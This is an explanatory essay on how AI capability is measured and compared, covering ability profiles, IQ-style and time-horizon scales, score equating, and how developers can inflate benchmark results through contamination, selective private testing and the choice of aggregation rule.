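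Google DeepMind published a similar framework in March 2026. It lists ten abilities, including attention, learning, memory, metacognition and social cognition, and proposes giving the same tasks to models and to a representative sample of adults. A model would then get a score for each ability relative to the range of human performance. This would address the complaint that most benchmarks have only a single human score for comparison, or none. But the framework is only a plan for a profile, and some of the abilities do not yet have good tests, so Google DeepMind launched a public competition to design them.

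The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, relies more on expert judgement. Its AI Capability Indicators, introduced in 2025, have nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and the physical handling of objects. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. Experts read the research and decide which level the best systems have reached. The scales cover robots as well as language models, and a minister can understand them without knowing what a benchmark is. However, they describe AI as a whole, so they can't help anyone choose between two products. A single level can also cover several years of progress.

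### Prediction, cost and trust

The predictive results of the three approaches are hard to compare directly because the researchers used different models and questions. ADeLe had the hardest test, predicting results on whole benchmarks that were new to it. SkillEval's new questions came from the same five benchmarks as its old ones, and Zhang and colleagues tested predictions within one subject at a time. The profiles based on human abilities have no comparable results. They are meant to describe how AI compares with people, which may be what a government wants, but a buyer should not treat them as forecasts.

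These methods require different kinds of work. ADeLe needs no other models' results, but each new model has to answer up to 16,108 questions. A shorter version with 6,179 questions gives nearly the same profiles. SkillEval first needs millions of answers from thousands of models, but it can then profile a new model with few questions by choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. With 20 questions chosen this way, it predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as with 100 chosen at random. Assessing a model by hand against *A Definition of AGI* takes skilled people's time, and they have to repeat the work for each new model or version.

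Every method also requires readers to trust somebody's judgement. ADeLe relies on the judgement of the people who wrote its rubrics and of the language model that applies them. Anyone can check this judgement by reading a question and deciding whether its ratings make sense. A factor is harder to check, because its meaning depends on which models and tasks were in the table and on how the analyst rotated the results. With expert panels, readers can examine the reasons for a rating, but they cannot repeat the procedure and expect the same answer.

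A law firm that wants a model to review leases would get the most from demand ratings. It could write a few hundred questions about its own leases, have a language model rate them, have its lawyers correct any ratings they thought wrong, and compare the demands with each model's profile. SkillEval's 100 skills come from benchmarks that do not focus on law, and GPT-5's full marks for reading and writing do not show whether it would notice a missing break clause. But once the firm has questions with known answers, it could also test the two or three most promising models on them directly, and use the profiles only to choose those models.

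## Putting different tasks on one scale

Suppose a profile gives a model 120 for coding and 105 for law. A reader will probably conclude that the model is better at coding than at law, and may also think that a 15-point gain is the same amount of improvement in either subject. Both conclusions require a unit that means the same thing for both kinds of work. Most units testers have tried are based on human performance, such as how many people a model outperforms or how long people take to do the same work.

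### Counting the people who can do as well

*What AI scores while we can still keep score* bases its Math-IQ on how rare a result is. An AIME qualifier, at 1 in 600, is 2.93 standard deviations above the mean on a bell curve, which gives a Math-IQ of 144. The highest level is a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. About one American achieves this every two years, or 1 in 8 million births, which is 5.16 standard deviations above the mean and gives a Math-IQ of 177. In July 2026, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note 3.0 became the first AI systems to get all 42 points under the official grading.

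These figures are based on the assumption that nobody who never entered could have matched the result. Suppose instead that for every pupil who qualifies for the AIME, nine others could have qualified with coaching. The rarity is then 1 in 59, and the Math-IQ falls from 144 to 132. The same correction lowers the score for a perfect IMO result only from 177 to 171, because a tenfold change in rarity corresponds to fewer standard deviations that far from the mean.

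Another weakness of the IMO figures is that the Math-IQ of 171 for a gold medal depends on the rules of the contest as well as on the difficulty of the mathematics. Each country can send only six pupils, so at most six Americans a year can win gold, however many could solve the problems. Adults cannot enter.

Mathematics is the easiest field for this method because it has contests at successive levels, with published results. Reviewing leases has no such contests. Even with perfect data, rarity among all adults would be a poor unit for professional work. An IQ-style score of 120 means the top 9 per cent. Probably fewer than one adult in ten can program, so a model that scores 120 for coding might be unable to code. A score of 105 means the top 37 per cent, which for law would include many people who have never studied it.

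### Two sites that give models an IQ

AI IQ, a site created by the engineer Ryan Shea, covers more than 50 models. According to VentureBeat, the site groups 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, and averages a model's scores for the four. It converts each benchmark result to an IQ using what it calls "hand-calibrated difficulty curves". Benchmarks that are easy or prone to contamination have lower ceilings, and missing results reduce a model's score.

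In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score on the IQ scale, about 136, while GPT-4 Turbo, the leading model of October 2023, had about 75. A true IQ of 75 would put GPT-4 Turbo below 95 per cent of adults, which is hard to believe of a model that could write working code and answer university-level questions. Shea's curves produce these units, which look like human percentiles, and critics complain that Shea has not fully explained how the curves were made.

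The site also gives an "EQ" score for emotional intelligence, based partly on a test that Anthropic's Claude marks. To offset possible favouritism, Shea subtracts 200 Elo points from Anthropic's models on that test. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that would win 76 out of 100 comparisons with an opponent is then rated as its equal. Some correction may be fair, but one this large can determine how the models rank.

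Tracking AI takes a more literal approach and gives models IQ test questions. It uses a public test from Mensa Norway and an unpublished set of questions that models are less likely to have seen in training. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in July 2026 that several versions of GPT-5.6 had scored 136 on the unpublished set, the first models to pass 130 on it (*GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明*). Claude Fable 5 scored 130. Models had already passed 140 on the public test. The lower scores on the unpublished set may mean that some models had learned the public answers, or just that the unpublished questions are harder.

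The two sites can disagree about the same model. VentureBeat reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on a ranking based on Tracking AI's Mensa test. On the human IQ scale, about 1 person in 50 would score at least 131, and about 1 in 300 would score at least 141.

Mensa-style tests consist of abstract pattern puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on such puzzles hardly correlated with average scores on standard benchmarks among the ten models they studied, so a score of 136 on a Mensa-style test is weak evidence of how well a model handles law or coding.

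### A different group, a different score

Even on a real exam, the same score can give very different percentiles depending on which candidates it is compared with. In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise. Eric Martínez disputed that percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The percentile appeared to be based on February sittings in Illinois, which many candidates take because they failed the previous July.

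Martínez estimated that the same score would put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile of first-time test-takers and about the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, it was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. In IQ units, GPT-4's overall result is 119 against the February candidates, 105 against first-timers and 99 against those who passed. The whole gap between 120 for coding and 105 for law could therefore come from comparing the model with weak candidates in coding and typical ones in law.

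In *Nobody is doing AI benchmarking right*, Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault call for benchmark makers to publish the full distribution of human scores, which would let readers choose the comparison group themselves. Where that is impractical, they want results for at least two groups of different ability, with people and models tested under similar conditions.

One of their examples is ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose makers reported that a human panel had scored 100 per cent. This meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. On average, panel members solved 66 per cent of the puzzles they attempted, where an attempt meant looking at a puzzle for more than five seconds. They had limited time and earned money for correct answers, so they had good reason to skip hard puzzles. A model that scored 80 per cent would be below the panel on the first figure and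 above it on the second.

Better human data takes a long time to collect. Lenthall-Cleary and Gaboriault's reasoning test takes a person between 5 and 50 hours, and they admit they have very few human results.

### Calibrating scores to the whole world

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using a single reference group for everything, the population of the world. They start with ADeLe's demand levels and try to give each level a meaning in terms of people:

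level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer a question correctly, and B is the base. Each step up the scale divides the number of people who would answer correctly by B. If B is 10, a question that 1 person in 100 would answer correctly is at level 2, and one that 1 in 1,000 would answer correctly is at level 3.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimated p. They collected text-only questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS and a public collection of reasoning tests called ICAR. They gave a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the test-takers. The model then estimated the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health, and for how much people forget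 after leaving school.

To check such estimates, the researchers had language models predict a full sample's success rate from the results of one subgroup, such as its younger members. On ICAR, the best language model was wrong by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when the researchers assumed that everyone did as well as the subgroup.

On TIMSS, the errors were 12 to 16 points, and the estimates correlated with the true success rates at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated with the true rates at about 0.83, so the language models seem to have made the ordering of questions worse. Romero and colleagues also report that errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. Estimating success rates for the whole world is harder, because it requires extrapolating to people outside the sample, and nobody has the true figures to check against.

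If the estimates are roughly right, ADeLe's levels are not equivalent across abilities. ADeLe's designers had assumed a base of 10 throughout, but the estimated bases vary widely:

| Scale | Estimated base | Fall in successful people over three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 33,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 4,900-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 300-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 130-fold |
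| Comprehension | About 1 | Almost none |

A model that gains three levels in knowledge overtakes far fewer people than one that gains three levels in attention. For comprehension, questions with higher ratings were hardly any more difficult for people, so a model's level on that scale is almost no help in ranking it against people. For understanding other minds, estimated difficulty even fell as the ratings rose, probably because there were too few hard questions.

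After recalibrating the scales, Romero and colleagues conclude that, relative to people, current AI is stronger in knowledge than in other abilities. Readers of a profile want this kind of comparison between abilities, but this one depends on language models' guesses about people nobody tested, and on school tests with few questions at the hardest levels.

### Hours of human work

Testers can build a scale based on time by timing competent people on each task, without estimating how many people can do it. METR, a research nonprofit, has done this for software. It defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has an even chance of completing.

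METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who take one hour and four hours, that is two hours. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × log₂(human time)

This is an item response curve in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time people need to complete it. P is the model's chance of success, α depends on the model's ability, and β is how much the log-odds of success (the left side of the formula) fall each time the task length doubles. If a model has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.7, its chance of success is 33 per cent on a four-hour task and 80 per cent on a task of about 30 minutes.

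Hours are an attractive unit for a profile because they have a true zero, every profession uses them, and employers already pay for them. "Four hours in coding and 30 minutes in law" is also much easier to understand than "120 and 105".

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,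 although both are tenfold increases.

The scale also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project in advance. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the contractors on tasks from METR's code, according to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that an error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

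An error that affects every model equally leaves the trend within one field intact, but it can distort a profile that compares fields. If testers timed unusually slow programmers and unusually fast lawyers, and each error was a factor of 2.3, the ratio between a model's coding and law horizons would be wrong by a factor of more than 5.

Horizons have also grown too long for METR's original tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, gave o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes. A year later, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Few of the tasks were long enough to test such a model. METR (2026) had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. In May, METR warned that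 measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update METR published on 20 November. Its full title also describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

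Legal work also needs judgement, so METR's time horizons for software should not be applied to it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, though often with less reliable data.

Even within technical work, the kind of task matters. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which used the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict horizons that METR had not measured. Real research is also messier than self-contained tasks that software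 can mark, which probably explains some of the gap.

### When scores are interchangeable

Exam boards had to deal with similar problems long before AI, because they need to compare candidates who took different versions of an exam. Converting scores so that they are interchangeable is called equating. Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set out five widely used conditions for it in 2000:

- Both tests measure the same ability.
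- Both are equally reliable.
- The conversion works both ways, so that converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score.
- A candidate has no reason to prefer one test to the other.
- The conversion is the same for every group of candidates.

Only tests of the same abilities, such as two editions of one exam, can come close to meeting these conditions. For tests of different abilities, test designers can offer at most a concordance, which pairs scores that are equally rare in some group. American colleges use one for the SAT and the ACT, admission tests with different content. It pairs an ACT score of 30 with an SAT score of about 1370. This helps a college compare applicants, but someone who got 30 on the ACT would not necessarily get 1370 on the SAT.

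A concordance between coding and law would depend heavily on the group tested. Suppose that 84 per cent of business graduates score below 70 on a coding test and 84 per cent score below 55 on a law test. The concordance pairs 70 with 55, and both become 115 on the IQ scale. Among law graduates, however, 98 per cent might score below 70 on the coding test and only 30 per cent below 55 on the law test. The same two scores would then become 131 and 92.

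"120 in coding, 105 in law" therefore makes sense as a statement about rank in a named group. It could mean that the model codes better than 91 per cent of business graduates and handles legal questions better than 63 per cent of them. It cannot mean that the model has 15 more points of some ability that both tests measure, and a law firm could not use the coding score in place of the law score. Romero and colleagues say their method can "equate" difficulty levels on ICAR and TIMSS, but those tests measure different things, so by Dorans and Holland's standards the result is a concordance.

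Equating is a realistic goal when evaluators replace an old edition of a coding benchmark with a new one that requires the same skills. Even then, if they make the new edition much harder so that it can test stronger models, it may not meet the conditions for equating, because it will measure weak models less reliably.

### Known order, chosen intervals

Scores within one column may also lack a fixed unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that tests can show which of two models is better but not by how much. Temperature has equal intervals, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as going from 20 to 30. The essay argues that no scale of AI capability has this property, because the size of each interval comes from a curve the modeller chose.

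IQ is the simplest case. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because test publishers stretch the raw scores to fit a bell curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a logistic curve to convert benchmark scores to capability, and a different curve would give different intervals. Take three models that score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on one benchmark:

| Curve | Gap from 50% to 73% | Gap from 73% to 88% |
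|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.0 unit | 1.0 unit |
| Straight line | 23 points | 15 points |

Progress is steady on the logistic curve but slowing down on the straight line, although the order of the models is the same on both. Epoch's researchers compared the two on real benchmark data and found that they fit almost equally well (0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the straight line, where 1 is perfect), so the data did not show which was right.

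Time horizons raise the same problem more dramatically. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. In minutes, that gain was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about 8 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5's. The essay finds that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so nearly the same results can appear as a fairly straight line when plotted as scores or a steep exponential when plotted in minutes.

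The time people need for a task may itself grow exponentially with its difficulty. This possibility weakens the defense that time horizons use real units, minutes, which METR measured. In the essay's example, a question from a mathematics doctoral exam could take the essay's author weeks of study and a doctoral student far less. Few people would say that the student is better at mathematics by the same factor.

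School testing has a similar problem. To track children over several years, specialists have to join tests of increasing difficulty into one scale, which they call vertical scaling. Depending on the method, children's progress appears to speed up or slow down with age, and there is little evidence to show which is right.

Data can sometimes help to choose a curve. Chess officials replaced the normal curve in their ratings with a logistic one because weaker players were winning more often than the normal curve predicted. Nguyen and Fithian compared several curves for METR's data, and theirs predicted held-out results better than the baseline. But even if a curve predicts success more accurately, equal steps along it may not be equal gains in ability.

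Item response models have a meaningful interval in one special case, when every question has the same slope, because each extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question. The essay accepts this but points out that the interval describes success on test questions, and the relation between that success and skill at the work could take almost any shape. It considers money the least bad alternative, since what customers will pay for an upgrade at least measures what the upgrade is worth to them.

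For most purposes, a buyer does not need the distances between scores to be meaningful. Stretching or squeezing a scale does not change which model ranks higher in a column, or whether a model is above a pass mark, because the mark moves with the scores. It also does not change predicted success rates. A model that solves 65 per cent of logic questions at level 3 still solves 65 per cent of them if the level is renamed 30 or 300.

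Success rates are also the easiest figures to compare between columns. If a model completes 90 per cent of a firm's coding tasks and 60 per cent of its contract reviews, the firm can estimate how much checking each kind of work will need without comparing the model with any group of people. For the estimate to hold, each set of tasks has to be a fair sample of the firm's work. The estimate also becomes unreliable for tasks harder than any the model has attempted, because it then depends on the choice of curve again.

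### When models outperform everyone tested

Percentile ranks cannot separate models that beat everyone in the norm group. Converting the scores to IQs separates them only by assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, even above the highest score observed. Suppose that 1,000 adults take a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the best of them scores 85. Two models that score 96 and 99 get IQs of 169 and about 174. On a bell curve, about 1 person in 470,000 would score at least 96 and about 1 in 2 million at least 99, but a sample of 1,000 adults is far too small to check those rates.

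A scale based on rarity can't describe a human rank above an IQ of about 195, which corresponds to one person in the world's population. *What AI scores while we can still keep score* mentions AI's disproof of the general Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, as a plausibly superhuman result. Nobody can count how many people could do something that no person has done. A time scale has the same limit, since a task that no human can complete has no human completion time.

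Models will surpass people in some fields before others. In a profile that uses human units, the coding score could stop changing from one model to the next while the law score still changes. The gap between the two scores would then shrink with each improvement in law, even if coding ability were improving faster.

One solution is to compare models with each other, as is done with chess programs. The best chess programs never lose to people, and they make so few mistakes that ordinary games between them usually end in draws. Organisers therefore start games from positions that favour one side, to see which program is better at using an advantage or defending against one. This gives a ranking, but its units are no longer tied to human performance.

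*What AI scores while we can still keep score* also describes a proposal to let AI write the test. A model would show that it had surpassed human ability by writing questions whose answers experts could easily check but could not find with ordinary tools. One reader objected that a model could do this without being clever, for example by scrambling a secret phrase with a standard one-way code, which anyone can check but practically nobody can undo. The author replied that another AI should be able to solve the questions. That would rule out the scrambled phrase, but the result would then depend on which other AI took the test.

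## How developers can game a single score or a profile

A common scale lets buyers compare models, which gives developers more reason to care about their scores. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually shortened to the claim that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The American social scientist Donald Campbell made a broader claim, known as Campbell's law, that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. If a school drills its pupils for a mathematics test, the scores become misleading, and the pupils may also learn less science.

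### Four ways to raise a score

Suppose Model A can handle 30 per cent of contract questions, and a public test has 100 such questions. The model's developer could make it look better in four ways without making it better at contract questions in general.

The most direct way to game a score is to train the model on the test. Suppose a model would otherwise score about 30 on a test of 100 questions. If its training data includes 40 of the questions with their answers, and it memorises them all, it will get those 40 right and about 18 of the other 60, for a score of about 58. This contamination can be accidental, because test questions and close copies of them circulate on the web, where developers collect training data. Outsiders can rarely find out how much contamination there is, because the leading developers keep their training data secret.

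A developer can tune a model to a test's format by training it on thousands of questions in the same style, without using any from the test itself. The model might learn, for instance, that the longest of four options is usually right. Some of the gain in score may reflect real knowledge, since practice on contract questions can teach a model about contracts, so this tuning is hard to distinguish from ordinary training.

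A developer can also make 20 versions of the model, test them all in private and submit only the highest scorer, which will probably be lucky as well as good. Or it can run one version on 20 benchmarks and publish the eight that make it look best. Each of those eight figures would be accurate, but together they would mislead. (Some developers may instead want a low score, to avoid regulation.)

### What happened when states judged schools by test scores

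American states have long held schools accountable for their pupils' scores on state tests. Samples of pupils also take the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with much lower stakes. If higher state scores reflect real learning, most of the improvement should also appear on NAEP.

In Kentucky in the 1990s, most of it did not. Lee, McIntire and Coladarci (2004), in *Exploring Data and Methods to Assess and Understand the Performance of SSI*, give the percentage of pupils who reached the "proficient" level in mathematics:

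| | State test, 1992 | State test, 1996 | NAEP, 1992 | NAEP, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth grade | 5 | 14 | 13 | 16 |
| Eighth grade | 13 | 28 | 14 | 16 |

In standardised units, the gain on the state test was about four times the NAEP gain in fourth grade and six times in eighth. Inflation may not explain all of the difference. The two tests covered somewhat different material, and Kentucky dropped its multiple-choice questions during the period, which makes the years harder to compare. But scores tend to fall just after a test changes format, so the change should have made the state gains smaller.

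Teachers' accounts suggest that the early score gains were inflated. Koretz, Barron and colleagues report in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed the gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

Texas had a similar gap. Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, found that between 1994 and 1998 fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the state test, depending on the ethnic group, but by only 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas pupils improved more on NAEP than pupils nationally, but their gains on the state test were larger still, so real progress and inflation can occur together. Nationally, the real gains seem small. Education Week (2011) reported a National Academies study in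 which the gains from school accountability shrank to about 0.08 standard deviations on outside tests.

Inflated scores can still be informative. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared trends in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the change across the pandemic. State scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of 0.05 standard deviations every two years, compared with 0.08 in two earlier studies. But the two sets of trends had correlations from 0.47 to 0.9, depending on the period and the assumptions about error. Anyone who knows the average bias can therefore subtract it and still learn something from the state test.

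Researchers disagree about what causes score inflation. Daniel Koretz, who has studied it for decades, blames predictability. Koretz (2005), in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores*, argues that matching a test closely to the curriculum does not prevent inflation. Kentucky's test was designed around the state's standards, and Koretz wrote in Education Week (2008) that it produced some of the most serious inflation on record. In his view, scores inflate when teachers can roughly guess what will be tested and neglect other material that matters. *Source of Lake Wobegon* disputes that high stakes are to blame and considers other factors, such as lax test security. AI testers can largely solve the problem by keeping their questions secret if security is the main cause, but secret questions in a familiar style will not be enough if the main cause is predictability.

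### Why rewarding one task draws effort from another

Scores can mislead even when nobody games the test. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the worker earns more by shifting time to them from the others. An employer who needs all the tasks done may therefore do better with a fixed salary than with a bonus, even if the measurements are perfectly accurate.

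The same reasoning applies to a developer with a limited training budget. Suppose it has 100 days of computing time, and spending *d* days on a skill produces a score of 10√d. If it spends 50 days each on coding and contracts, it scores 71 on both. But if customers choose models by an index that covers only coding, the developer spends all 100 days on coding, where it scores 100, and its contracts score falls to zero. The coding score is accurate, but the index has risen by 29 points while the average of the two scores has fallen from 71 to 50.

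Real developers face weaker pressure than this, because customers eventually notice when a model is bad at contracts. If Epoch AI's "deep" explanation of the general factor is right, training on code also helps with contracts, so the two skills may not compete for training time. But if the abilities are separate, neglecting contracts does not lower the developer's score on the index. A profile with a contracts column would again give the developer a reason to work on contracts, but not on skills the profile leaves out.

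*The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) applies Holmström and Milgrom's result to schools and finds a conflict in test design. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, a testing agency needs some questions of known difficulty, so it often reuses a fifth or more of the previous test. These questions work best when they are representative of the whole test, but that also makes them ideal for coaching. Neal therefore recommends two separate systems, a low-stakes one for measuring pupils and one with less predictable questions for judging teachers.

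AI testers can avoid much of this conflict. Unlike last year's fifth-graders, last year's model can be tested again unchanged, as long as somebody still has a working copy. A tester can therefore write entirely new questions and link the two years by running both old and new models on them. Models with downloadable weights are the most dependable for this, because no developer can withdraw them.

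### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective testing in AI comes from LMArena, a voting site then called Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of the site's contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that the site let some developers test several versions in private and publish only the best one's score. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of 2025. No academic laboratory tested any, so Singh and colleagues concluded that only certain developers knew private testing was available.

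Picking the highest score from several versions of a model biases the result upwards, even if all the versions are equally good. Each score equals the version's true level plus an error, and the highest score tends to have an unusually favourable error. If the versions are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the highest score overstates the true level on average by about 0.85s with 3 versions, 1.5s with 10 and 2s with 27.

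Singh and colleagues tried this by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The published margins of error are roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95 per cent intervals, s is about 11, and a developer with 27 identical versions could expect about 22 extra points from luck. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but reports about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the simulation is a poor guide to the size of the gain.

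Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4 and 19.2 per cent of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. To measure the effect of such data, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from the site's prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but brought little benefit on other tasks. The model had been tuned to a format, and as in Kentucky, a second test showed this. But ArenaHard is not the live site, so the experiment does not show how much a real developer's leaderboard position would improve.

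LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that any developer could submit more models for testing and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models the public could not try. The first point would answer the complaint about unequal treatment if every developer had known about the option, but the luck bonus would exist even if every developer could get it. The second point is reasonable, though the site could publish the number of versions tested without naming them. It could also discard the votes from private testing and rate the released model only on new ones. The new votes would have fresh errors, which would remove the luck bonus but keep any real advantage of the chosen version.

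Cohere, whose models compete on the site, led the study, as the paper discloses. Cohere's stake in the results is a reason to check the paper's interpretation, but the two scores for one model are hard to dispute.

### How many tests a developer would have to rig

A composite score may be easy or hard to rig, depending on how it combines results. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats each test as a voter and each model as a candidate. Training a model on a test is like bribing a voter to move a candidate up the ballot. The paper measures difficulty by the number of tests a developer has to train a model on to put it in first place. It assumes that the model scores 100 per cent on every test it trained on, and that its other scores stay the same.

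They worked out how many tests each model would need to train on, for every model in two collections of results. One is HELM's results for MMLU, which cover 22 models and 57 subjects. The other covers 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows the number of tests for the median model.

| Rule for combining results | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
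| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tests. The last rule averages a model's win rates across the tests. Its win rate on a test is the share of models that it matches or beats. This rule held up best on both collections.

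The average is vulnerable because big gains on a few tests can outweigh the results on all the others. Suppose the leader scores 80 on each of ten tests, and a rival scores 80 on seven and 20 on the other three, for an average of 62. If the rival's developer trains on the three weak tests and scores 100 on each, its average rises to 86. The win rate limits this tactic because a model that comes first on a test gets the same credit whether it wins by one point or by 50, so a huge lead on one test cannot offset a poor rank on another.

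An average score is most vulnerable to gaming near the top of the table. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14 per cent) could rank first on average score after training on five subjects or fewer. Only one could under mean win rate or pairwise majority, presumably the model already in first place. In the Artificial Analysis index, which is a weighted average, GPT-6 Astra could have closed its one-point gap behind Opus 5.5 by solving seven more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0.

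Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to rig is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the problem for both collections.

Rigging would take more tests than these figures suggest, because in practice leaked questions may raise a score only part of the way and can make a model worse at other things. Mean win rate, like average rank, also has the drawback that adding a model can reorder the others. Partly for that reason, HELM switched from win rates to average scores in 2025, losing some protection against rigging.

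### Gaming a composite and gaming a profile

A developer can raise a composite score by targeting the tests that are easiest to rig, because a gain on those tests counts as much as a gain on any other. A profile has no total to raise, so rigging the contracts test improves only the contracts score, and a developer who wants to look good on every task has to work on each one.

Separate scores also make suspicious results easier to see. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted new models' scores from five known ones with a median error of 4.8 points. If a model's other scores predict 45 for contracts and it scores 75, the 30-point gap is about six times the median error, which gives a tester good reason to try the model on new questions. In a composite of ten equally weighted tests, those 30 points would add only 3 and look like ordinary progress. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability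 in K–12 Education*, describe a Chicago study that similarly used unusual patterns in test scores to identify about 5 per cent of teachers as likely cheats.

A surprising score does not prove gaming, because honest specialisation can produce the same result. Model A's 90 for code would look suspicious even if its developer had simply trained it well on code. If a developer inflated every score by 10 points, the profile would show no odd pattern.

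Individual columns, however, are easier to move than a total. Take a profile of ten columns with 100 questions each, and a model that would normally get half the questions right in every column. Each column then has a typical error of 5 points, and the total has one of 1.6. The developer could expect these gains:

| What the developer does | Gain in one column | Gain in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on 10 leaked questions from one column that the model would have failed | 10 points | 1 point |
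| Submits the luckiest of 27 equally good versions | 10 points | 3 points |
| Advertises the luckiest of the ten columns | 8 points | None |

The last tactic, which requires no cheating, is to put the model's best task score in the headline of its announcement. Even if the model is equally good at everything, its scores will vary by chance, and the highest will probably look like a strength. A law firm that reads only the contracts score is therefore using a less reliable number than the total, though the total is less informative about contracts.

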